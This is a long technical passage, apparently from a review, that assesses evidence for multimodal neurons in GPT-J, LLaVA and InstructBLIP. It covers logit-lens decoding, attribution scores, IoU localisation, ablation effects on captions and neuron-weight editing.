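Decoding assumes that the middle layers share a space with the output. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly on the residual stream, where the method is called the logit lens. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes findings that the logit lens is unreliable for some models, particularly in earlier layers, and that the idea of one shared space for all layers is too simple. According to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), one explanation is that the middle layers use a rotated version of the output space. The tuned lens undoes the rotation with a separate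 learned map for each layer. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) adds that the assumption may hold less well for components inside a layer, such as the MLP, than for the residual stream.

We have more reason to expect readable lists in the early layers of some models than of others. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) chose layers 4 and 18 of a Gemma model that uses the same matrix for input and output words. For a Llama model, they chose layers 18 and 22 because the residual stream is closest to the output space there. GPT-J has separate input and output matrices, so its early layers have no direct link to the output words.

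Decoding a neuron that fires on image patches requires the further assumption that its output vector reaches the last position unchanged. But the attention head that carries the vector there multiplies it by matrices, and a later MLP may also change it, so the neuron may promote words other than those in the decoded list.

A random direction would hardly ever have "rivers", "river", "lake" and "lakes" as its top four tokens, so when a neuron does, the shared-space assumption probably holds well enough for that neuron. A list of fragments is harder to interpret, because it may come from a neuron with no clear meaning or from one whose meaning only becomes readable after later layers have transformed it.

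A readable list can also be incomplete, because most neurons mix several concepts and the top ten tokens may reflect only the strongest. Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method that splits a neuron's weight vector into several directions, each of which promotes a small set of tokens. They used a language model to describe each direction and write example texts that fitted the description. Depending on the model and layer, 46 to 71 percent of the descriptions correctly predicted what activated the neuron more strongly. A simpler method, which took successive groups of tokens from the ordinary decoded list, did no better than chance, so reading further down the list is evidently not enough to find a neuron's other concepts.

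### The dictionary filter

Many high-scoring neurons decode to word fragments or punctuation. To exclude these, Schwettmann and colleagues call a neuron interpretable if at least seven of its top ten tokens are English dictionary words of three letters or more. About half of the high-scoring neurons meet this criterion.

The filter tests only whether the tokens are words, not whether they are related to each other or to the picture. Neuron 8219 in layer 5 has the top tokens "portion", "regime", "sector", "situation" and "component". It would pass if at least two of its next five tokens were dictionary words, even though its list has no obvious connection to the sports picture on which it scored highly. Conversely, some meaningful lists may fail because they contain word fragments such as "veh", the start of "vehicle".

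Schwettmann and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen neurons pass. So a pass rate of one half could mean that the score selects unusually readable neurons, or that about half of all GPT-J neurons in those layers have lists made up of words.

### What the units look like

The paper's supplement lists the 20 highest scores for each of seven randomly sampled pictures. Each score is for one neuron at one patch, so a neuron can appear more than once. The notation L12.u9058 means neuron 9058 in layer 12.

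| Unit | Top tokens | Highest score | Pictures, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L12.u9058 | swimming, Swim, swim, fishes, water | 0.0062 | 1 |
| L17.u10507 | rivers, river, lake, lakes, River | 0.0049 | 1 |
| L8.u562 | vehicles, vehicle, cars, veh, Vehicles | 0.0063 | 1 |
| L11.u9566 | traffic, network, networks, Traffic, network | 0.0090 | 1 |
| L8.u14504 | upstairs, homeowners, apartments, houses, apartment | 0.0071 | 1 |
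| L10.u927 | onds, rog, lys, arrow, ond | 0.0087 | 3 |
| L10.u4819 | pieces of non-Latin characters, quotation marks, Marketable | 0.0051 | 3 |
| L9.u15864 | lihood, a code-comment symbol, Advertisements, punctuation | 0.0036 | 5 |

L12.u9058 tops the list for a picture with water in it, and most of the other entries for that picture concern rivers, lakes, coasts or swimming. L8.u562 is listed for a picture where about 14 of the 20 entries concern vehicles, driving or riding. Some neurons match their picture less closely. L11.u9566 combines road traffic with networks, so it only partly fits a street scene. L6.u11916, with "herd", "racing" and "horses", also scores highly on the vehicle picture. It may respond to something that animals and vehicles share, such as moving in a group, but a list of tokens isn't enough to tell.

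The last three rows are harder to explain. L9.u15864 is among the top 20 neurons for five of the seven pictures, including those whose other neurons relate to sport, food and water. L10.u927 has the highest score for one picture, ahead of neurons for training and racing. According to the estimate, these units raise the target word's logit, but nothing in their lists relates to any target.

The way the score is set up probably contributes to this. It compares each neuron with a baseline of zero, so a neuron that fires equally on every picture can still get a high score. Kramár and colleagues use a second input as the baseline instead, which for pictures would give

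(Z − Z_other) · ∂y_c/∂Z

A neuron with the same Z on both pictures then scores zero, so only neurons that distinguish the pictures remain. The target may also matter, because the score uses only the logit of c. A neuron that raises the logits of all nouns together scores well, although it doesn't make "car" more likely than "horse". Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using the difference between the logits of the correct word and a competing one. Either change might remove units like L9.u15864 from the lists, though nobody seems to have tried either on GPT-J.

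The unreadable tokens in these lists may have another cause. Avrahamy and colleagues warn of "glitch tokens", which appear so rarely in training that their vectors can end up with extreme lengths. Such a token can rank near the top for many unrelated output vectors. If some of the unreadable tokens are glitch tokens, their presence in the lists reflects the vocabulary more than the neuron.

The scores are small, so each vehicle neuron is only one small contributor among very many. If the scores are in logits, as the formula implies, removing L8.u562 from its best patch would lower the target word's logit by about 0.006, making the word 0.6 percent less likely relative to any other. The scores of the 20 entries for the vehicle picture add up to 0.118. If their effects add, removing all 20 would make the word about 11 percent less likely relative to any other.

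In the same picture, 19 of the 20 entries come from patch 132, a little below the middle. This may reflect where attention collects information as much as where the vehicle is, because the score depends partly on the derivative, which can be large only at patches that attention in later layers reads from. BEiT has also already mixed information between patches, so a high score at one patch is weaker evidence that the vehicle is there.

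### Which layers they are in

Schwettmann and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring neurons for every picture in the COCO validation set and found most of them in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28 layers. Those six layers contain about a fifth of the model's neurons, but they account for 106 of the 140 entries for the seven sample pictures.

They connect this to previous work that located factual knowledge in the earlier MLPs of language models. But part of the pattern follows from scoring neurons at patch positions. In the final layer, a neuron's output at a patch cannot reach the last position, because no attention comes after it, so its score there must be zero. Neurons in the layers just before have few attention layers left to carry their output to the last position. In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) score neurons at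 the last position, without gradients, and find multimodal neurons mostly in higher layers of other models.

Most high-scoring neurons are in layers 5 to 10, but decoding tends to work better in later layers, as *Backward Lens* (2024) notes for the residual stream. The clearest published examples, the horse neuron in layer 14 and the water neuron in layer 12, are both in layers after this range.

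### Do the words match the pictures?

Individual examples can mislead, so Schwettmann and colleagues also measured how well the neurons' tokens matched 1,000 random COCO pictures. They compared each neuron's list of tokens with the picture using CLIPScore, and with five human captions using BERTScore, which matches words by their vectors in another language model. For each picture they kept the highest score among its neurons, then averaged over pictures. As a control, they shuffled the pairs so that the neurons found for one picture were compared with a different one.

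| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens nearest to random vectors | 19.22 | .3286 |
| Neurons, shuffled pairs | 21.74 | .3627 |
| Neurons, own picture | 23.43 | .3848 |
| GPT-J's captions | 23.62 | .5251 |
| Five nouns from human captions | 27.89 | .4470 |

The first and last rows come from a separate test of the image prompts and help show the scale. These CLIPScores are lower than the 63.6 that Merullo and colleagues reported for BEiT's captions, apparently because these figures omit the factor of 2.5 that the standard definition applies to the similarity.

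Schwettmann and colleagues describe the neurons as competitive with GPT-J's captions on CLIPScore, since the neurons score 23.43 and the captions 23.62. The comparison favours the neurons because each picture has one caption but up to 100 neurons, and only the best neuron counts. The highest of 50 independent scores from the same bell curve would lie about 2.2 standard deviations above the average. The neurons' scores are surely not independent, so the real advantage is smaller, but 23.43 must still overstate how well a typical high-scoring neuron matches its picture. The captions are also a low standard, since nouns from human captions score more than four points higher.

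The shuffled pairs are a fairer comparison because they were also chosen as the best of many. The neurons score 1.69 points higher than the shuffled pairs on CLIPScore and .0221 higher on BERTScore. Each gain is about a quarter of the gap between the shuffled pairs and the human nouns. Schwettmann and colleagues don't report the spread of these averages, but with 1,000 pictures, differences this large are unlikely to be chance, so the match between neurons and pictures is real but modest. The neurons score far below the captions on BERTScore, but this gap means little because BERTScore gives sentences higher scores than lists of tokens when the reference is a sentence.

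The scoring step also makes some agreement between the neurons' word lists and the picture likely in advance. The derivative of the target word's logit with respect to a neuron's activation tends to be larger when the neuron's output vector points towards that word. Choosing neurons that raise the logit for "horse" will therefore favour neurons whose lists contain horse-related words, and those words will fit the picture whenever the caption does. The link between score and word list would be almost exact for a neuron in the last layer at the last position. It is weaker for a neuron at a patch in layer 7, because many layers lie between its output and the logit, so agreement there is more informative.

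Shuffling cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it changes both the target word and the picture. A stricter control would compare the chosen neurons with others that have equally large derivatives for the same word but are inactive on the picture. If the chosen neurons' lists still fitted the picture better, the better fit would have to come from what makes those neurons fire.

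## Do these neurons respond to specific things, and do captions depend on them?

A neuron's word list comes from its output vector alone, so it doesn't show what makes the neuron fire. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the high-scoring neurons fire on the part of a picture that contains the object, and whether they fire less on pictures of other things. They also ablated the neurons to measure how much the captions depend on them.

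### Where in the picture the neurons fire

A neuron has one activation at each patch, so its activations on a photograph form a 14 by 14 grid. The researchers enlarged this grid to 224 by 224 pixels, blending neighbouring values to fill in the new pixels, and kept only the pixels above the 95th percentile as a mask. They apparently took the percentile within each photograph, so the mask would always cover 5 percent of it. They then compared the mask with the area each object occupies, as marked in COCO.

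The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the mask and the object share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

IoU = |mask ∩ object| / |mask ∪ object|

Suppose a horse covers 40 of the 196 patches, and the mask covers about 10, 8 of them on the horse. Together they cover 40 + 10 − 8 = 42 patches, so the IoU is 8/42, or 0.19. A mask entirely on the horse would still score only 10/40, or 0.25, because it is too small to cover the whole animal. A randomly placed mask would overlap the horse by about 2 patches and score 2/48, or 0.04. An IoU value therefore means little on its own, and comparing neurons on the same picture is more useful.

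Schwettmann and colleagues did this for 12 COCO categories, using pictures with a single annotated object. In every category, the high-scoring neurons matched the object's outline better than random neurons from the same layers. Match scores for individual neurons vary widely, from 0.06 to 0.68 across eight example pictures. In one of these pictures, the horse neuron (2019 in layer 14) has a match score of 0.36, while a layer 7 neuron that promotes "riders" and "rides" has a score of 0.53.

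The selected neurons' advantage over random neurons probably comes partly from how they were chosen. A neuron gets a high attribution score only if it is active at some patch that affects the first noun of the caption, and in a picture with one object, that patch will often be on the object. Random neurons are chosen without this requirement. It would be fairer to choose the neurons on one set of horse pictures and measure their masks on another.

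A good match also doesn't mean that a neuron is specific to the object. On another of the eight pictures, the masks of three neurons fit the same object about equally well. The neuron that promotes "aircraft" scores 0.26, the one that promotes "larvae" and "insects" scores 0.24, and the one that promotes "birds" scores 0.23. These neurons may respond to flying things in general, or to anything that stands out against the sky.

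The test also doesn't account for how strongly a neuron fires. If every mask keeps the top 5 percent of the picture, weak and strong responses produce masks of the same size. *Network Dissection* (2017), which used IoU to test units in image classifiers, describes a stricter procedure. It sets one cut-off per unit, keeping only the highest 0.5 percent of the unit's activations across a whole collection of pictures, and calculates a single IoU over that collection. A unit that fires on both horses and buses then gets a lower score for horses.

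*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises that procedure for counting a unit as a concept detector once its IoU reaches only 0.04. The threshold is less lenient than it looks, because most pictures in the collection don't contain the concept. If a concept fills 1 percent of the collection's pixels, a unit firing at random would score about 0.003. On a single picture of a large horse, however, a unit firing at random would score 0.04.

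### Whether they fire on other pictures

The attribution score uses a baseline of zero, so the search might just find neurons that are highly active on every picture, as Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge. Such neurons could still do well on the outline test if they responded to whatever stands out from the background.

To check, the researchers chose 10 varied classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by subject, and took 200 random training pictures from each. They found the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each picture and applied the dictionary filter. For each class, they kept the 20 neurons that appeared for the most pictures. They then measured each set's average activation over all patches of held-out pictures from all 10 classes.

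Each set of neurons was most active on its own class, whereas neurons that fire on everything would have been about equally active on every class. This is better evidence than the outline test because the pictures are new. The measurement also uses only activations, so the derivative of the target word's logit cannot influence it.

However, the result is based on averages over 20 neurons, and a few selective neurons can make the whole set look selective. Suppose 5 neurons have an activation of 2 on their own class and 0 on the others, while the other 15 have an activation of 1 on every class. The set then averages 1.25 on its own class and 0.75 on the others, even though three quarters of its neurons don't distinguish between classes. The classes were also chosen to be diverse, so a neuron that fires on any animal would look selective for one kind of dog if the other classes were mostly objects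 and buildings.

The dictionary filter also affects this result, because it removes some neurons before the test, including neuron 15864 in layer 9, which scored highly on most of the sample pictures. The ImageNet result therefore rules out the simple alternative only for the readable neurons. About half of the high-scoring neurons were not tested.

### What happens to the captions

A neuron that fires on images of horses may not affect the caption. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises this objection to the IoU method in general, because the method doesn't show whether removing a unit would change what the network does.

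For every image in the COCO validation set, Schwettmann and colleagues ablated neurons in order of attribution score and measured the probability of the target word, the first noun of the original caption. Ablating 6,400 neurons this way reduced that probability by 80 percent on average, while ablating 6,400 random neurons from the same layers left it largely unchanged.

The 6,400 neurons are about 1.4 percent of GPT-J's 458,752. If all of them were in layers 5 to 10, where most high-scoring neurons are, they would make up 6.5 percent of the neurons in those layers.

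The researchers also had GPT-J write new captions after ablating between 50 and 6,400 neurons. The supplement gives eight examples, six of which are below.

| Original caption | 50 top neurons ablated | 400 ablated | 6,400 ablated | 6,400 random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog with a cat | a dog and a cat | a lion and a lioness | a tiger | unchanged |
| a man and his horse | unchanged | the soldiers | the soldiers | unchanged |
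| a man surfing on a wave | a man in a kayak on a lake | a man in a kayak on a lake | a girl in the water | unchanged |
| a cake with a message written on it | unchanged | unchanged | the day | unchanged |
| the facade of the cathedral | the facade of the church | the exterior of the church | the exterior | the facade |
| the bridge at night | the bridge | the bridge | the night | unchanged |

The captions lose detail from the picture but stay grammatical throughout, so the ablation does not destroy GPT-J's ability to write. The dog and the cat become other animals, which suggests that the remaining neurons still convey the broad category. "The day" probably means that the image no longer affects the caption, because "A picture of the day" is a stock phrase that GPT-J could produce from the text alone.

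These captions are a crude measure because GPT-J always picks the most probable token. A tiny change in probability can switch the caption when two words are nearly tied, while a large change may not affect it. The dog picture's caption changes erratically as more neurons are ablated. It becomes "a lion and a zebra" with 100 neurons ablated, returns to "a dog and a cat" with 200, and changes to lions again with 400.

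The horse caption is also hard to interpret. The search chose neurons for their effect on "man", because that is the caption's first noun, but ablating them also removes the horse from the caption. The neurons may have carried information about both, or a horse may no longer be a likely continuation once GPT-J has begun with "the soldiers".

The supplement repeats the ablations using only readable neurons, and the comparison suggests that the unreadable ones matter. Removing the top 100 neurons of any kind changed the caption for the man and his horse to "the soldiers on the road". Removing the top 100 readable neurons left the caption unchanged, even though these included every readable neuron in the first group. The change must therefore have depended on neurons that decode to fragments, punctuation or other unreadable tokens. The surfing picture shows the same pattern with 50 neurons.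 For the cake picture, however, the caption changed after removing 100 readable neurons, compared with 800 neurons of any kind.

### Would any neurons chosen this way lower the word?

Removing the top-scoring neurons must make the target word less likely if the attribution score works, whatever else those neurons do. The large effect of removing them is good evidence that the score works for groups of neurons, which was uncertain because such estimates have errors. It is much weaker evidence that the neurons have a special role in handling images.

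Random neurons are also a weak baseline. Many are inactive on a given picture, so ablating them changes almost nothing. Some active ones raise the target word's logit and others lower it, so their effects largely cancel.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose no neuron in GPT-J is specialised for anything, and each changes the target logit by 0.00025, with half raising it and half lowering it. Removing 6,400 of the neurons that raise the logit lowers it by 6,400 × 0.00025 = 1.6, which makes the word 80 percent less likely relative to any other word. Removing 6,400 at random typically changes the logit by √6,400 × 0.00025 = 0.02, which changes that relative likelihood by about 2 percent. A network with no neurons specialised for horses could therefore produce almost exactly the published result.

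GPT-J surely does have specialised neurons, given the word lists and the ImageNet test. The difference between ablating chosen neurons and ablating random ones adds little to that evidence.

Experiments on other models show that switching off chosen neurons can do far more damage than switching off random ones, even when the chosen neurons have no specific connection to images. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied LLaVA-1.5, a model whose language part was also trained on images. They ranked its neurons by how active they were on pictures from ten categories, such as dogs, sofas and trains. Switching off the top five made the model produce only end-of-text tokens. The same five neurons had this effect for every category, and without them the model also failed on pure text. Switching off five random neurons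 had a negligible effect. Another model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after at least 1,200 neurons were switched off.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, used a similar comparison to study reasoning. They identified neurons that matter both in text models and in related models that accept images, and switched them off in three of the models that accept images. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical questions about images, fell to zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons did less harm. They conclude that the shared neurons are "both necessary and specific" to this kind of reasoning. The drop to zero is a reason to doubt that the neurons are specific to it, because a model that still wrote sensible answers would presumably get a few right by luck. These models may have stopped producing usable text altogether.

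GPT-J did not collapse in this way, since its captions were still fluent. It behaved more like LLaVA did when Lu and colleagues damaged its image encoder or projection, which left it able to write but describing the wrong things. They measured damage to image description and damage to language separately, using CLIPScore for how well the text matched the picture and perplexity for how well the model predicted text. Schwettmann and colleagues did not report a comparable measure of GPT-J's general language ability after ablation.

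### Controls that would separate the two roles

The simplest improvement would be to set each neuron to its average over many other photographs instead of to zero. Like using a second picture as the baseline for the attribution score, this would exclude neurons that fire equally on everything. If the target word still became much less likely, the drop would be due to what the neurons contribute on this particular picture.

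Another check is to switch off the neurons chosen for one picture while GPT-J captions a different one. If switching off the neurons chosen for a horse also makes "cake" less likely in the caption for a cake, they probably help to produce nouns in general. If "cake" is unaffected, their role is narrower.

Neither check shows whether the neurons help GPT-J read images or help it produce the word "horse" in any context. One could test this with text by ablating the neurons that scored highly on horse photographs while GPT-J completes a sentence such as "The cowboy saddled his". If "horse" became less likely here too, the neurons would help produce the word whether the input was an image or text. If it didn't, their contribution would depend on the image prompt. In the first case the neurons would be no less multimodal, but the ablation would have impaired GPT-J's general ability to produce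 the word.

The positions at which the neurons are switched off would also matter. Each neuron has an activation at every position in the sequence, and Schwettmann and colleagues do not specify whether they switched it off only at the image patches or also at the words "A picture of" and in the caption. Switching it off at the last position would directly affect the choice of the next word, even if the neuron had done nothing at the patches.

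Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, made this kind of comparison for three newer models. They wrote five tasks with matching image and text versions, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. For each version, they estimated which MLP neurons and attention heads mattered most by swapping in activations from a prompt with a different answer and measuring the effect. They did this separately for the positions that held the picture or list, the question, and the start of the answer.

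At the positions that held the picture or list, the two versions shared almost no important components. The overlap, corrected for chance, was 12 percent in the question and 38 percent at the final position. Nikankin and colleagues then exchanged components between the versions. Components that handled the question and the answer worked nearly as well in the other version, but those that handled the picture or list did no better than random components.

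If GPT-J worked the same way, the neurons that process a photograph of a horse would mostly differ from those that process the word "horse", and ablating them at the patches would leave text about horses intact. But these three models are weak evidence about a frozen one, because they were trained on images, Gemma-3 from the start of its training, and could have developed separate neurons for pictures. GPT-J could only use the neurons it already had. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also describes, within one model of this type, some neurons that fire mainly on images and others that fire on both images and text for the same thing, such as doughnuts.

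### Single neurons and groups

In all eight ablation examples, the first noun of the caption remained after GPT-J's 50 highest-scoring neurons were removed. It first disappeared after somewhere between 100 and 3,200 were removed. These results don't support the idea, which the name "multimodal neuron" might suggest, that GPT-J depends on one neuron to recognise and name a horse.

The small attribution scores are consistent with this. The highest score in the seven sample pictures is 0.0214, for a layer 7 neuron that promotes "animals" and "kittens", and it corresponds to making the target word only about 2 percent less likely. The average effect per neuron is far smaller, since an 80 percent fall spread over 6,400 neurons is roughly 0.0003 logits each.

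Averaging neurons can also locate an object better than any single neuron does. In the picture where the horse neuron scores 0.36, the best single neuron reaches 0.53, and the average of all the top neurons reaches 0.68. Each neuron seems to respond to a different part of the animal or its rider, or to miss some of it, and averaging fills in the gaps. In four of the eight example pictures, though, at least one neuron does better than the average.

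The evidence therefore fits a group of neurons with overlapping roles better than a dedicated neuron for each object. The horse neuron may still be one of the larger contributors to "horse". But Schwettmann and colleagues always removed at least 50 neurons before generating new captions, so these captions don't show how removing the horse neuron alone would affect GPT-J.

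## Can rewriting a neuron change what the model says it sees?

Ablation removes what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Another test is to change what it adds, so that a neuron promoting "cat" promotes "monkey" instead, and see whether the caption changes to match. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, using two later vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP.

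Only one of these systems has a frozen language model. LLaVA connects CLIP's image encoder to Llama-2-13B-Chat through a projection. Its developers first trained the projection alone, then trained it together with the language model on conversations about pictures. A LLaVA neuron that responds to cats may have acquired that response in the second stage.

InstructBLIP's language model, Vicuna-7B, stayed frozen, so its neurons are the better evidence about text-only models. But the network in front of it is much more powerful than GPT-J's single matrix. A Q-Former, trained on pictures paired with text, condenses the encoder's patch vectors and the user's instruction into 32 vectors, which a linear layer then maps into Vicuna's input space. The Q-Former could do much of the translation into language before Vicuna receives the input.

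### Scoring a neuron just before the word

Pan and colleagues score each neuron at the last position in the sequence, at the moment the model is about to produce a noun. With o for the neuron's activation there, v for its output vector and e_w for the unembedding row of word w, the score is

s = o × (e_w · v)

This score is what the neuron adds directly to the logit of w, apart from the model's final rescaling of the residual stream. It needs no gradient, so one ordinary run of the model is enough to score every neuron for any word. It ignores everything later layers do with the neuron's output, so it is most accurate in the last layer and less reliable the earlier the layer.

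The gradient score used on GPT-J is computed at image patches, so it finds mostly early neurons that respond to the picture. Pan and colleagues score neurons at the last position, after attention has brought information there from the patches, so they find mostly late neurons that help produce the word. For a photograph of a snow-covered church, their top three LLaVA neurons for "church" are in layers 31, 34 and 39, and layer 39 is the last of 40. In InstructBLIP, which has 32 layers, the top three are in layers 21, 27 and 29.

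A neuron at the last position may also be responding to the caption so far. Before LLaVA writes "hat" in one caption, it has already written "a man wearing a yellow", and a text model would predict clothing next even without a picture. Pan and colleagues score every noun in a caption, so some of the neurons they find may depend little on the image. Giving LLaVA the same words with a blank picture would identify those neurons.

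Some evidence suggests that the LLaVA neurons do respond to the picture. Pan and colleagues mapped the neurons' activations at the image patches and found them concentrated on the object that the noun names. Unlike the GPT-J search, their selection method did not use patch activations, so it doesn't explain this match. But they show the match only for LLaVA and only in example pictures, without measuring how much the activations overlap with the objects' outlines. The same map isn't possible for InstructBLIP, the frozen model, because its 32 vectors don't correspond to places in the picture.

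### Do the neurons' words match the noun?

To test whether the neurons carry the right meaning, Pan and colleagues captioned 1,000 pictures from SBU, a collection of captioned web photographs. They decoded the ten highest-scoring neurons for each noun and compared the tokens with the noun. They repeated this for neurons chosen by gradient score, using each neuron's maximum across patches, and for the neurons most active at the last position. They rated the match with BERTScore and two similar measures, MoverScore and BLEURT.

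| Model | How the neurons were chosen | BERTScore | MoverScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Most active | 0.236 | 0.664 | 0.086 |
| LLaVA | Gradient score | 0.652 | 0.678 | 0.100 |
| LLaVA | Pan and colleagues' score | 0.794 | 0.730 | 0.214 |
| InstructBLIP | Most active | 0.626 | 0.656 | 0.071 |
| InstructBLIP | Gradient score | 0.339 | 0.663 | 0.089 |
| InstructBLIP | Pan and colleagues' score | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.160 |

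The new score comes out ahead in every column, largely because of how it is defined. One of its two factors, e_w · v, also determines how high the noun w ranks when the neuron is decoded. Choosing neurons with a high score for "church" therefore favours neurons whose decoded lists contain "church", which the comparison counts as a success. In the church picture, the top LLaVA neuron decodes to "church", "Church", "churches" and the German "Kirche" and "Kirchen". The gradient score depends on the output vector only indirectly, through many layers, so it has no such advantage.

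I'd trust the BERTScore column least. In InstructBLIP, BERTScore is far higher for the most active neurons, which decode to emoticons and fragments in the church example, than for those chosen by the gradient score. The two groups have similar scores on the other two measures in both models.

Three further tests measure whether the neurons are stable and selective. In the first, Pan and colleagues shuffled the image vectors before passing them to the language model and checked how many of the top neurons stayed the same. More stayed the same when neurons were ranked by their score than by the gradient score. However, they counted only nouns that appeared in the captions both before and after shuffling, and a model tends to use the same late neurons when it writes the same noun. Shuffling also leaves some spatial information in place, because the encoder has already mixed information about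 position and surroundings into each vector.

The second test compared five pictures whose captions share a noun. With the new score, more than 20 percent of the top 100 neurons for that noun were common to the pictures in LLaVA, and mostly more than 40 percent in InstructBLIP. With the gradient score, the overlap was mostly under 10 percent in LLaVA and under 30 percent in InstructBLIP. Chance overlap would be close to zero, so a stable group of neurons does write each noun. But the test again favours the new score, because its e_w · v term is the same for every picture with that noun.

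To test specificity, Pan and colleagues compared the neurons' scores for related and random concepts. The top ten neurons averaged 2.333 for related concepts and 0.014 for random ones in LLaVA, and 1.774 and 0.008 in InstructBLIP. This gap is weaker evidence of selectivity than it appears, because a neuron whose output vector promotes "church" will score near zero for "banana" regardless of what makes it fire. The ImageNet test on GPT-J is better evidence because it compared activations on different kinds of picture.

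### Adding noise to the output vectors

Pan and colleagues then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every number in the output vectors of each noun's top five neurons. LLaVA originally captioned one picture "a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky". With noise in the "sky" neurons, it wrote a fluent caption that described the tree but didn't mention the sky. Noise in the "branches" neurons produced a string of meaningless syllables, and noise in the "tree" neurons made the model repeat a phrase about a garden. Noise in five random neurons left the caption unchanged.

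The noise is very large compared with the original weights. LLaVA's output vectors have 5,120 numbers, so the added vector has a length of about 0.5 × √5,120, or 36. Individual weights in such models are typically around 0.02, so the original vector would be about 1.4 long. Each chosen neuron adds a large random vector to the residual stream whenever it fires, while a randomly chosen neuron that is inactive multiplies the same noise by almost zero. The experiment confirms that the chosen neurons are active at the relevant moment, but any other strongly active neurons might have caused similar damage.

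### How the edit works

The targeted edit replaces the noise with a calculated change. Let e_0 be the unembedding row of the old word, such as "cat", and e_1 that of the new word, such as "monkey". The edit adds a vector Δv to the neuron's output vector v, giving v' = v + Δv, and uses gradient descent to reduce

loss = o (v' · e_0 − v' · e_1) + β‖Δv‖

The first term falls as the neuron promotes "monkey" more and "cat" less. The second term penalises large changes. Pan and colleagues usually edit the top five neurons, start from Δv = 0, and take 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and β = 4. They hold the activation o at its value for the original picture.

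The gradient of the first term is o(e_0 − e_1) at every step, so for a positive activation the edit always moves the output vector along e_1 − e_0, or "monkey minus cat". The original vector v affects neither the direction nor the size of this change.

The size is more surprising. Write D for the length of e_1 − e_0. The first term pushes Δv outwards with a constant strength oD, and the penalty pulls it back with a constant strength β, because the penalty uses the length itself rather than its square. If oD is below β, Δv stays near zero. If oD is above β, Δv keeps growing for as long as the procedure runs, so the loss has no minimum and only the number of steps limits the change. With 1,000 steps of 0.001, the final length is about

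‖Δv‖ ≈ oD − β

When the neuron fires at its original strength, the edit raises the logit of "monkey" relative to "cat" by oD(oD − β), ignoring the final rescaling and the later layers. As an invented example, suppose D is 1.5 and β is 4. At an activation of 2, oD is 3, which is below β, so the edit has no effect. At an activation of 3 the relative logit rises by 2.25, and at 4 it rises by 12. Small differences in activation can therefore determine whether the edit does nothing or raises "monkey" far above every competing word.

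This also explains how editing five neurons can change a noun even though removing 50 from GPT-J did not. Removing neurons only takes away what they were contributing, while editing them adds a new contribution that can be much larger. The number of neurons edited is therefore weak evidence of how many the model normally uses to name a cat.

### From cat to monkey, clock and iPhone

Both models originally gave the same caption for a picture of a cat.

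| New word | LLaVA after the edit | InstructBLIP after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | a white cat sleeping in a tree | a white cat sleeping in a tree |
| monkey | a white monkey sleeping in a tree | a white monkey sleeping in a tree |
| clock | three clocks in a row: "a clock clockwise", then one on a tree and one in a tree | a white clock sleeping in a tree |
| iPhone | a white iPhone lying on a tree stump | a white iPhone 3Gs sitting on a tree stump |
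| food | a white food in a tree | a white food sleeping in a tree |
| computer | a white computer mouse resting on a tree branch | a white computer sleeping in a tree |

The new word appears every time, though some captions are barely coherent. LLaVA may repeat "clock" because the cat is still in the picture, so the edited neurons keep firing after the model has written the word once. The version of the paper published in 2024 has a fluent caption for this edit.

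Pan and colleagues also edited LLaVA on one picture of a bird and tested the edited model on others. The original caption described a bird walking on a beach. After the edit from "bird" to "horse", LLaVA described a horse walking through the water and enjoying the waves. It also described a horse in a pond when shown a second picture, which it had previously captioned as a bird in a puddle on a city street. An edit to "cat" carried over in the same way. The caption for a picture of a river and a waterfall did not change.

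Pan and colleagues conclude that the neurons play a decisive role in turning image features into text. The edit is weak evidence for this, because adding enough "monkey minus cat" to any neuron that is active at the last position should produce "monkey". The other pictures are better evidence. A neuron that fired on every picture would have pushed the river caption towards "horse" as well, so the unchanged caption suggests that the bird neurons had little activity there. However, only one unrelated picture was tested, and a photograph of a dog or an aeroplane would have been a harder test than a river.

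The method also works only for single-token words. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, developed a way of finding neurons without this limit. They used fuzzy sets, in which a neuron can belong to a concept to some degree, to describe how the neurons relate to concepts. They changed the neurons' activations instead of their weights and improved the model's answers to questions about images. Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, also based an editing method on neuron scores.

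### Does the model now see a monkey?

The edit doesn't change the neuron's input vector, so the neuron still fires on the same things as before. On the first pass through the picture, everything the model computes before that neuron also stays the same, except for the effects of other edited neurons in earlier layers. If the cat neurons are in layers as late as those of the church neurons, few layers remain that could use the altered output for anything except choosing the next word. The edit looks much more like a change of word than a change in what the model takes from the picture.

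The captions fit that interpretation. InstructBLIP's clock, food and computer are all white and asleep in a tree, just as the cat was. The iPhones lie or sit on a stump, but a language model that has just written "a white iPhone" would probably avoid "sleeping" anyway, so the change needn't mean that the model is adapting to a different object. The same applies to the horse enjoying the waves.

Questions that avoid the noun would distinguish the two possibilities better. One could ask the edited model whether the picture contains an animal, how many legs it has, or what sound it makes. If the model still answered as it did for a cat after the clock edit, the edit would have changed only the name and left the information about the cat intact.

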